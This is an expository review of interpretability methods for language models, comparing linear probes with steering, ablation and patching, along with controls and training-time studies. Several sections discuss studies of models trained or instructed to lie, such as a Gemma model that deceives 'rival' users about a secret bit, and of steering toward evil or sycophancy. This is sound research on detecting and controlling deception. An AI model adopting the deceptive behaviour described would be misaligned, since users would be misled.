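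As λ grew, the ridge probe in Llama-2-7B turned toward the DAS direction and then away from it, so a larger penalty is not always better. Researchers also cannot simply pick the direction with the most variance. The best ridge direction had a variance of 3.83, while the largest principal direction, which contributed little to it, had a variance of 25,570. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to output a simple and a complex feature of its input, which it did perfectly for both. Just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%, although both had the same role in the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore chose λ by trying interventions, so their remedy already requires the causal test.

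### Probes that sort examples into two classes

Probes for harm or honesty usually predict a class, and the derivation above doesn't cover them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, study a counterpart for two classes:

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ_W is the covariance of activations within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. Along each principal direction of Σ_W, the formula divides the difference in averages by the variance plus λ, much as ridge regression does with the covariance between inputs and targets. As λ grows, the direction of w approaches that of Δμ.

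The experiments covered a range of λ in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and compared directions at steering strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in averages. For truthfulness, however, steering with the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference in averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. A direction that classifies well can therefore steer behavior poorly, but how poorly depends on the concept, and all of these probes had some effect.

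Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had found a similar gap for logistic regression, the most common kind of probe. If the directions for truth and some other feature are not perpendicular, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature. They fitted probes to statements about cities and used them to shift LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 1 means that the model accepts the false statements as confidently as true ones, the logistic probe scored 0.13 and the difference in averages scored 0.77, although the two classified such statements about equally well. The gap nearly closed in the 70B model, where the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. *MURANO* (2026) later reproduced the result for the difference in averages in the 13B model, using a training set that also contained negated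 statements.

An intervention along a probe's direction can therefore fail for two reasons. The network may not use the information, as in the two-number example, or it may use the information along a direction that the probe missed. Checking for the second possibility by also intervening along the difference in averages takes little extra work.

### A truth probe taken apart

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe whose direction does affect behavior. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, was instructed to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements "True" or "False". The probe separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, which confirms earlier evidence from interventions that truth directions can influence a model's output.

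To see which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case of 16,384. Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i and, on a given input, a strength f_i. The probe's score is then roughly

w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

They ranked the features once by |w·d_i|, the feature's alignment with the probe, and once by the gradient, which measures how much the gap between the "True" and "False" logits responds to a small change in f_i. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the probe's top 100 features are still missing from the gradient list.

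Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features high in both rankings changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for random features. The 27% came from removing 54 features; removing 16 changed 13%. The gap was smaller when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

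A further comparison, which changes the interpretation of these numbers, includes 16 features chosen for how much they contribute to the probe's score on actual inputs. That contribution depends on both their alignment and their strength. The last column shows the shift relative to the probe's normal score.

| 16 features removed | Answers changed | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
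| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The group of features that changed the most answers was selected using only the probe and the activations, without any information about the model's output. The features with the largest gradients did no better than those most aligned with the probe, so ranking features by gradient does not identify the ones the model uses either. Alignment alone is not enough because a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active, just as a direction in which activations vary little can have a large regression weight but contribute little to the prediction.

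Almost all the changed answers went from "True" to "False". In one run on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers that way and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the signal that a statement is true. But subtracting a feature's whole contribution also removes its average, so some of the effect could be a shift toward answering "False" whatever the statement.

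### Weakly readable and still influential

A network can also use information that a probe fails to read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information about the whole image, and the model takes its answer from that token.

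They compared an image of two objects, A and B, with a copy from which they had removed B. Object A looks the same in both images. If its token represents only object A, replacing the token's activation in the one-object image with its activation from the two-object image should change nothing. In the middle layers, however, the replacement changed the model's count from 1 to 2. The token must therefore carry some information about the total count, and the model must use it, even though linear probes on object tokens in those layers recovered the count poorly.

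In the final layers, probes on object tokens were more than 90% accurate, yet replacing those tokens no longer changed the model's count. The model had apparently stopped moving information from them to the CLS token by then, so that information could not affect the answer. Probes on the CLS token were about 90% accurate by the middle layers, but replacing it changed the answer only in the final layers. Before then, the object tokens were probably still adding information to the CLS token, which overrode the replacement. Huang and Chang found the same patterns across 20 pairs of images.

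The final-layer object tokens show that a probe can accurately read information the network does not use. The network can also use information that a probe reads poorly, as in the middle-layer tokens, though the evidence for this is less clear. The dataset had only 750 training images for ten possible counts, so a probe with more data might have read the middle layers better. Transplanting a token also had only a partial effect in harder cases. When the source image had three objects, transplanting the rectangle's token raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3. This is consistent with the token containing rough information about the count, which a probe would also read imperfectly.

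Marks and Tegmark report a similar case in LLaMA-2-13B. A direction fitted to separate likely from unlikely text classified truth poorly, doing worse than chance on some datasets. But moving false statements along that direction scored 0.70 on their scale from 0 to 1. Likelihood and truth were strongly correlated in the statements they tested, which may explain much of the effect.

Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, shows that a computation can use information that a linear probe cannot read. The result depends on every intermediate state, but the probe would find nothing in any of them. Lampinen and colleagues present it as an extreme case and note that it is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be partly why trained networks tend toward simpler formats.

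Probe accuracy can still help predict which interventions will work. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions for giving way to a user in three language models. Ablating the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behavior, while ablating the one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate at which the model changed its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Even the score of 0.632 was significantly better than chance. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but the results suggest that some failed interventions used directions that were never good probes.

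## What do steering, ablation and patching each show?

Steering, ablation and patching all change an activation while the model is running, let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. For a single direction v, they share one formula:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the edited one, and c is how far the edit moves h along v. The interventions differ in how they set c.

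| Intervention | c | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | α, a number the researcher chooses | Can this direction move the output? |
| Ablation | −(v·h), or m − v·h | Does normal behavior need this direction? |
| Patching | v·h(A) − v·h(B) | Does this direction carry the variable that differs between inputs A and B? |

Steering adds the same amount regardless of what the activation already contains, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. The first ablation formula sets the component along v to zero, and the second sets it to its average m over many inputs. The average is usually safer because zero may be far outside the component's normal range.

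Patching needs two inputs. Suppose request A asks how to poison a dog and request B asks how to feed one. The researcher runs the model on A, records the activation's component along v, then runs the model on B with A's component in place of B's. If v carries the information the model uses to decide whether to refuse, the model should now refuse to explain how to feed a dog. Researchers can also replace a whole activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then answers "Paris", that activation matters for recalling where landmarks are, but the test doesn't show which part of it does.

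Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns v from the results of patching instead of taking it from a probe. The researcher first states a hypothesis about the task, such as "the model refuses if the request is harmful". For each pair of inputs, the hypothesis gives the output y* that the model should produce on B if the variable took its value from A and everything else stayed the same. DAS patches along v and adjusts v by gradient descent to minimize

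L(v) = −(1/N) Σ log p(y*ₖ | Bₖ, h′ₖ)

where N is the number of pairs and the model's own weights stay fixed. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe a general version that learns an invertible matrix instead of one direction. The matrix converts the activation into blocks of coordinates, one for each variable in the hypothesis and one for everything else, so that a researcher can swap a single block between inputs. The score is the share of new pairs on which the model gives the predicted output.

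A direction learned this way may still carry only part of the variable. In Emneby and colleagues' birth-year experiment on Llama-2-7B, patching along the DAS direction removed only about half of the error. Other directions or layers may also carry the birth year, or the model may not have learned some of the dates.

### Steering can overstate normal use

Suppose a model refuses a request when its refusal logit is positive, and the logit is

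2b + 0.1a

where a carries the harm label and normally lies between −2 and 2. The natural contribution of a is then at most 0.2 in either direction. Setting a to zero changes the logit by at most 0.2, and patching in a value of a from another request changes it by at most 0.4. Steering a by 10 raises the logit by 1, five times the most that a ever contributes by itself.

If b follows a standard normal distribution, steering turns answers into refusals on about 19% of requests, while ablation changes the decision on fewer than 8%. A researcher with only the steering result would overestimate how much the model relies on a.

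Successful steering shows that a path runs from the direction to the output. This rules out a case like the two-number network of the previous section, where steering would fail at any strength. To find out how much the model normally uses that path, the researcher has to keep the edit within the range that v·h covers on ordinary inputs. Many experiments go well beyond that range, and Grant and colleagues mention some that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

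### Choosing and reporting a dose

Most current transformers rescale the residual vector before each layer reads it, so the effect of an edit depends on its size relative to the activation. An edit of norm 40 is 80% of the length of an activation whose norm is 50, but only 10% of one whose norm is 400. If activation norms grow during training, an edit of fixed size has less effect at later checkpoints, and a direction can seem to lose influence even when it hasn't. Shrinking norms can make it seem to gain influence.

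Layers differ in the same way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the median norm in Gemma-2-9B rises from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer 40. A dose of 40 would be 48% of the median norm at layer 8 and 5% at layer 40. Jayabahu therefore divides each dose by the median norm at its layer, and all doses from that study are given in those units below.

A dose given as a fraction of the norm doesn't show whether an edit is natural, because the norm covers every direction and activations may hardly vary along v. If the standard deviation of v·h is 1% of the norm, a dose of 10% pushes the activation ten standard deviations along v. Reporting the dose both as a fraction of the norm and in standard deviations of v·h lets a reader compare checkpoints and see how far the edit went outside the normal range of activations.

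### When an intervention has no effect

Jayabahu's causal experiments illustrate most of the reasons an intervention can fail. They use a game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit and a user asks for it, claiming to be an ally or a rival. The main model, a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reinforcement learning, learned to tell allies the truth, and it lied to rivals on every trial.

Jayabahu first trained a probe for the bit on ally trials only. On those trials the true bit is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe could have been reading either. Its AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. A second probe, trained on both kinds of trial and about twice as many examples, scored 1.000. Since the prompt states the bit, this probe may only be reading a stored copy of it.

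Jayabahu then steered along the second probe's direction at layer 32 to see whether the model would start telling rivals the truth. The first doses were at most 0.086 times the median norm and had no effect. They might have been too small, so Jayabahu raised them to about 1.35 times the median norm, but at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. The first probe's direction did change answers at comparable doses, so a larger edit at that layer could affect the output.

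The test also could not detect a drop in truthfulness, because the model never told rivals the truth to begin with. Jayabahu therefore repeated it on Gemma-2-9B without the extra training, instructing the model in the prompt to deceive rivals. This version told them the truth on about 21% of trials, and only when the bit was 1. On trials where the bit was 1, the second probe's direction moved the rate of truthful answers between 37% and 52% across the range of doses. The first probe's direction moved it between 16% and 93%, although it read the truth less well.

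Steering effects can also cancel out across trials. In another version of the game, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. When Jayabahu changed the dose along the first probe's direction from −0.535 to +0.535 in Qwen2.5-14B, truthful answers rose by 84 on trials where the bit was 1 and fell by 35 on trials where it was 0. The overall rate would show only the net gain of 49 in 1,000. Reversing the sign of the dose on trials where the bit is 0 is one way to check for cancellation. Jayabahu tried this with Gemma-2-9B in the original game, but it added little because truthful answers on those trials stayed at zero with either sign.

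Ablating a direction can fail to remove information that the model also holds elsewhere. When Jayabahu removed the second probe's direction from the reinforcement-trained model, the model still told allies the truth every time, but a newly trained probe could still read the bit from the edited activations with an AUROC of 1.000. Removing two, four or eight directions at layer 32 lowered the new probe's AUROC to about 0.6. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.58 at the 95th percentile, so some information probably remained. At layer 24, the same procedure left the new probe's AUROC above 0.9. Since no ablation fully removed the bit, Jayabahu draws no conclusion from the unchanged behavior about whether the model needed it.

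Patching the entire residual activation reversed the model's answers, so something at that position affects them. But the patch replaced the bit, the user's role and the planned answer together, so it can't show which of these the model used.

The choice of layer also matters. In the version that Jayabahu instructed to lie, both directions completely controlled the answer at layer 24 once doses reached 0.92, but neither had much effect at layer 40 of 42. A researcher who had tested only layer 40 might have concluded that neither direction affected the answer.

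After a null result, researchers can try several ways of finding the direction. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles, writing out each step and backtracking from dead ends. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers steered with probe directions, differences between average activations, and vectors optimized directly to make correct answers more likely, but none of these consistently improved the model's reasoning.

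This makes it less likely that the probes merely found the wrong direction. Correctness itself may be a poor quantity to steer, because a signal that the current path is failing doesn't specify the move that would fix it. Intervening on correctness might have more effect on whether the model backtracks than on whether it solves the puzzle.

### Amnesic probing

Before steering became common in language models, researchers erased information from a model's activations to test whether the model used it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel et al., 2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured whether BERT could still predict words. It used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats on what is left until new probes do little better than always guessing the most common label.

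Such a procedure can worsen a model's performance just by removing a lot of its activation, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer when the word to predict was included in the input. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
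|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Part of speech gives the clearest evidence that BERT uses a property, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was almost as destructive, so most of the drop isn't evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Probes could detect the start of a phrase, but BERT apparently didn't need that information at this layer. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal across the six properties they tested, though six is too few to say much about the general relationship.

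A second control tested whether INLP had damaged other properties. Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in that case INLP had also removed other information. The same retraining improved the unedited model by 3 to 4 points, which weakens the full recovery as evidence that INLP removed only part of speech.

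The erased information could also return. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. INLP removes only what a linear probe can detect, so later layers may have rebuilt the part-of-speech information from what remained in another form.

A later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), raises further doubts about INLP. In two of its three cases, removing random directions had a bigger effect than using INLP to remove the property. This didn't happen with mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages, or with LEACE, which aims to block every linear probe while changing the activations as little as possible. Both methods also did better than INLP when the researchers gave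 the correct labels back.

### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention on harm should change all of the model's information about harm and leave everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turn these two requirements into scores. They train validation probes on separate data and apply them to activations before and after an intervention. If the aim is to change a property to a particular new value, completeness is

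C = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where P̂ is the validation probe's prediction after the intervention, P* is the prediction it should make, and δ is the total variation distance between the two, from 0 to 1. If the aim is to erase the property, P* gives every value the same probability, and a rescaled version of the formula keeps the score between 0 and 1. Selectivity S measures how little the predictions for other properties change. Reliability is the harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), so an intervention that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity.

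Canby and colleagues tested sentences like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", in which BERT has to choose a singular or plural verb. Each method was meant to change how BERT represents the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without affecting how it represents the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). The table gives results for the last layer at each method's most reliable setting.

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
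|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP, so the gap between them comes from how each method uses the probes' directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure has no natural counterpart. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so the validation probes were not trained on activations with number erased, and their predictions on such activations may be unreliable. INLP's low completeness could therefore come partly from how it was measured.

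Methods with higher reliability also tended to change BERT's choice of verb more, but no method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits scored highest in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. These results cover one grammatical property in an old model, so the ranking may not hold for harm or honesty. The distinction between completeness and selectivity still applies to those properties. An incomplete intervention may have no effect because some of the information remains, and an unselective one may have an effect because it changed another property.

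Values will often be hard to separate in this way. If a direction for harm also encodes unpleasantness or the topic of violence, either could be why steering along it produces refusals.

### Effects that the edit creates

Makelov and colleagues show that patching can send information along a path the model doesn't normally use. This can happen even though patching uses activations that the model itself produced, which makes it seem safer than steering.

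Suppose an activation includes two numbers, x and z. The first is 2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones, but no later layer reads it. The refusal logit includes the term 3z, but z is 0 on every request. Patching x alone changes nothing because x is disconnected from the output. Patching z alone changes nothing because z has the same value everywhere. Now take the direction halfway between them:

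v = (1, 1)/√2

For a harmful request, (x, z) is (2, 0) and its component along v is √2. For a harmless request, (x, z) is (−2, 0) and the component is −√2. Patching the harmful request's component into the harmless one adds 2√2·v, which is (2, 2), so (−2, 0) becomes (0, 2) and the refusal logit rises by 6. The model may now refuse the harmless request. The size of the edit came from x, but the edit changed the output through z, which never varies in normal use. The result looks the same as it would if v normally carried the harm label.

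Ablation gives the same false impression. Removing the component along v lowers the logit by 3 on harmful requests and raises it by 3 on harmless ones, as one would expect if the model relied on v to decide when to refuse.

Makelov and colleagues expect such pairs to be common in the hidden activations of MLP layers. The matrix that returns those activations to the residual stream maps many directions to zero, so there are many candidates for x. DAS is vulnerable to the illusion because it searches for any direction that has the right effect when patched. In one task, a language model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. DAS also found another direction for the same information that held up under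 further tests of the model's computation, so the method can succeed. Makelov and colleagues consider patching in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

Splitting the direction into two parts, one that later weights can read and one that they can't, can expose the problem. If neither part has an effect when patched alone, the effect of patching both together is an artifact of the edit.

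Patched activations can also be unlike any the model normally produces. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the activations of one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2·r from the center and so outside the disc, even though each coordinate is an ordinary value. They also found that edited activations departed from the natural distribution in experiments with average-difference directions, sparse autoencoders and DAS.

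Such departures do no harm if later layers ignore them, and Grant and colleagues stress that whether they do harm depends on the claim being made. An edit may change the intermediate computation without changing the output, which matters only for claims about that computation. To reduce the problem, they add a term to the DAS objective that penalizes unnatural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate.

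### Controls

The most basic control is to edit a random direction at the same layer and token and by the same amount. For steering, that means using the same α. For ablation and patching, the size of the edit depends on how much activations vary along the direction. Removing a random direction with almost no variance barely changes the activation, which makes any other direction look important by comparison. The random edit should therefore move the activation about as far as the real one does. Several random directions are better than one because they show how much the effect varies.

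To test the procedure that found a direction, the researcher fits another direction to randomly shuffled labels and runs the same intervention. If the shuffled-label direction works about as well as the original, the real labels contributed little. Shuffling also gives a baseline for checking an ablation with a new probe. Jayabahu's baseline of about 0.58 was above 0.5 because it is a high percentile and counts a reversed probe as informative. Having only 420 training examples per probe for 3,584 dimensions may also have raised it.

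Coherence checks test whether an edit has damaged the model's general abilities. The researcher measures how well the edited model predicts unrelated text, answers ordinary questions or follows the requested format. This matters because a model may stop giving harmful instructions only because it can no longer write sentences, which doesn't make it safer. Sadeghi and Becker matched steering strengths for the same reason.

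A dose curve should include positive and negative doses, and a zero dose run through the same code. In the version of Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu instructed to lie, steering along the second probe's direction raised the rate of truthful answers on trials with bit 1 from 42% at zero to 52% at a dose of 0.69. At the largest dose, 1.37, the rate fell back to 43%, so testing only that dose would have hidden nearly all of the effect. Jayabahu attributes the fall to the usual degradation at large doses.

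The evaluation also has to include cases where the intended effect and a simpler one would produce different answers. At layer 24, strong positive steering made Jayabahu's model always answer 1, so it told rivals the truth on every trial where the bit was 1 and lied on every trial where it was 0. If the evaluation had included only trials where the bit was 1, steering would have appeared to make the model honest. Even the full result doesn't show whether the direction represents the true bit or something else that favors answering 1.

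Comparisons across checkpoints need a further control, because refitting a probe gives a new direction each time. When Jayabahu varied only the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B, probes refit for each of 14 prompts had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. If steering along refit directions starts to work at some checkpoint, either the model or the direction may have changed. Also testing a frozen direction helps to tell which changed, if that direction still detects the concept at each checkpoint.

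Finally, the researcher should repeat the intervention on tasks that weren't used to find the direction or to choose the layer and dose. At layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, intervening with the first probe's direction changed the rate of truthful answers by up to 77 percentage points when the prompt stated the bit, but a direction fitted the same way changed it by only 8 points when the model had to work the bit out. The change of task may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests also had different starting rates and Jayabahu's records don't make clear which version of the model the second test used.

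## Does steering start to work when decoding does?

If a network used a representation as soon as it formed, steering along a probe's direction would begin to work at about the same checkpoint as the probe. Four studies have tested steering at many checkpoints, with very different results. *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, did not respond to steering toward anger until about 68% of the way through pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo-3 7B responded to steering toward evil after only 0.22% of its pretraining.

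*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found almost no effect from steering six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each, although probes were nearly perfect throughout. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found that when Pythia-1.4B had to recall which word went with which, steering corrected 2% of its errors at an early checkpoint and 67% at the last one. Both studies bear on how decoding and steering are related in general, but they test answer formats and word pairs, not values.

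### Anger in CrystalCoder

She and her colleagues saved a checkpoint every 15,000 steps. The base model was hard to test directly because its replies were unrelated to what users wrote. In one example, its reply to "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore!!!!" was an announcement of a new album. The team therefore fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogue before steering it.

The preprint *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this fine-tuning as one pass over a tenth of its dialogue data, which would be about 46 million tokens. But the settings it lists cover only about half a million tokens. Either way, the results come from fine-tuned copies of the checkpoints, and the same fine-tuning may have affected early and late checkpoints differently.

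To find a direction for an emotion, She and colleagues paired short scenarios, such as someone cutting into a line (anger) and an unexpected compliment (happiness). For each pair, they subtracted one scenario's last-token activation from the other's. They then took the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which the differences vary most. They multiplied this vector by 40, added it at each of the top ten layers, and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the replies.

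Steering for anger had no notable effect until about 68% of training, after which the ratings rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. Prompting could make the model express anger before steering could, and She and colleagues conclude that a model can represent a concept well before anyone can steer it.

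She and colleagues' measurements of the activations don't show that lag. They measured how strongly activations on new scenarios aligned with the emotion's direction. For anger, these scores looked like noise before 48% of pretraining and exceeded 0.8 in the upper layers after 68%. By this measure, anger became readable and steerable during the same stretch of training, and only the ability to express it on request came earlier. A probe trained on labels might have detected anger sooner, but they left such probes for future work.

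Steering may also have failed early because the direction was poor. At early checkpoints, the first principal component accounted for about as much variance as each of the next few, so no single direction stood out.

She and colleagues used the same steering factor at every checkpoint and did not scale it to the size of the activations, so the effective strength of the steering may have changed during training. They also report the best factor for Crystal models as 40 in their methods but about 10 in their limitations.

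In examples from the finished chat model, adding the happiness vector to the last seven layers with a factor of 40 hardly changed a reply, but adding it to the last eleven made the model gush about being "so happy". When behavior depends this sharply on the amount of steering, a gradual change in the model's sensitivity during training can look as if steering suddenly started to work.

The ratings also favor late checkpoints. Each time ChatGPT rated a reply, the prompt included the finished chat model's steered reply as an example of 10 out of 10. An early checkpoint might have scored lower because it expressed anger in a different style. She et al. do not report steering along random directions, so it is unclear how much of the change any large edit would have caused.

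A second experiment used multiple-choice questions, so it didn't need a judge. She and colleagues built directions from the difference between correct and incorrect answers on four question sets, then tested whether steering made the model more accurate. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones, and for two of the sets the improvement appeared only at the final checkpoint. The early losses could come from a noisy direction or from steering too strongly.

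### Persona vectors in OLMo-3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled the steering strength to the activations. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, without fine-tuning them. Base models continue text rather than follow instructions, so each prompt described a character called Alex as having the trait or its opposite, then began a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

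A second language model, acting as judge, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discarded continuations that did not pass 50 on both. The persona vector v is the average activation over the remaining text that showed the trait, minus the average over the text that showed its opposite. They steered with

h′ = h + c·μ·v/‖v‖

where μ is the average activation norm at that layer in the model they are steering. For evil, sycophantic and impolite, c was 0.5, so the edit was half as long as a typical activation. For humorous it was 0.3.

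The table shows how much steering with a checkpoint's own vector changed the trait score, both in that checkpoint and in the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. "n.s." marks changes that are not statistically significant.

| Source of the vector | Evil: same model | Evil: chat model | Sycophantic: same model | Sycophantic: chat model | Impolite: same model | Impolite: chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
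| 12.6 billion tokens | +9.7 | +0.1 | +12.1 | +4.7 | +16.9 | +0.8 (n.s.) |
| 415 billion tokens | +15.6 | +2.1 | +42.5 | +7.2 | +27.1 | +1.2 (n.s.) |
| 2.97 trillion tokens | +17.6 | +4.8 | +13.6 | +11.1 | +25.4 | +6.3 |
| End of base training | +16.5 | +11.3 | +16.2 | +7.1 | +38.1 | +9.6 |
| Chat model | +19.4 | – | +20.1 | – | +20.6 | – |

Steering with a checkpoint's own vector worked from 12.6 billion tokens onward. The effects were noisy, since the evaluation used only 20 prompts with ten continuations each. The sycophancy vector had no significant effect at 4 of the 15 checkpoints where the researchers could build one, and steering never raised humor by more than 9 points in the base model. For evil, the effect was about as large at 29 billion tokens (+20.4) as at any later point in pretraining.

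Controls make it unlikely that just any large edit would have had the same effect. At five checkpoints, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered with random directions and with vectors built from shuffled labels, using the same layer and steering strength. The real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large.

The evidence that early vectors transfer to the chat model is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The evil vector extracted after 12.6 billion tokens of pretraining changed the chat model's score by 0.09 points out of 100, which was statistically significant but negligible in practice. The impolite vectors had no significant effect until 2.97 trillion tokens, nearly halfway through pretraining. Only the early sycophancy vector had an effect comparable to later vectors.

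The 0.22% date also reflects the method. At 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, the model's continuations were incoherent or did not show the trait, so there was no text to build a vector from. In this design, steering could not appear before prompting elicited the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the representations may have existed earlier. They report how often prompting elicited each trait, but not probe accuracy, so their results can't show whether decoding came before steering.

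It is also unclear what the early vectors represent. At 21 billion tokens, one prompt asked how Alex would assess an overly optimistic plan. The steered continuation essentially described Alex being told he had great potential, and the judge scored it 77 for sycophancy. But sycophancy in this study means telling others what they want to hear, and here Alex was receiving the praise. The vector may have been steering the text toward flattery as a topic. Human raters agreed with the judge on 91% of comparisons, but each comparison paired a continuation scored below 20 with one scored above 70, so the comparisons didn't test borderline cases.

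The vectors changed considerably during pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, although two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero. In the final base model, the researchers also built evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Any two of these had a similarity below 0.5, yet each raised the evil score. A trait can therefore have several effective steering directions, and a failure to steer along one doesn't mean the others would fail.

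The main result also held in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model whose first available checkpoint comes at 1.4% of pretraining. Steering at that checkpoint raised the score for evil by 10.9 points and for impolite by 22.9, while the 8.5-point gain for sycophantic was not significant. For evil, a dose of 0.5 made the early checkpoints incoherent, so the researchers used 0.2 until 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 afterward. Scaling to the norm therefore doesn't make a dose equally disruptive at every checkpoint.

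### A null result across Pythia

Xun makes the most direct case that decoding comes first. The study covers Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. All four kinds of task contrast answer formats. One is a plain contrast, and the other three add distracting cues, an answer that conflicts with a learned expectation, or interference from related material. Xun gives no example prompts, so it is hard to judge what the probe might be detecting.

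The steering effect is a change in the answer score

s = z(t*) − max z(t), for t ≠ t*

where z(t*) is the logit of the designated answer token and the maximum runs over all other tokens. Xun adds λŵ to the activation at one layer, where ŵ is the probe's direction with length 1, and compares the average change in s with the effect of random directions of the same length.

Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onward. The model's own answer score separated the two classes much later. In the 12B model, the score's AUROC rose from 0.52 at step 1,000 to 0.91 at the end. At 43 of the 48 model checkpoints, the effect of steering was within two standard deviations of the average effect of random directions. Xun concludes that, at every model size, the distinction becomes readable before it has a causal effect.

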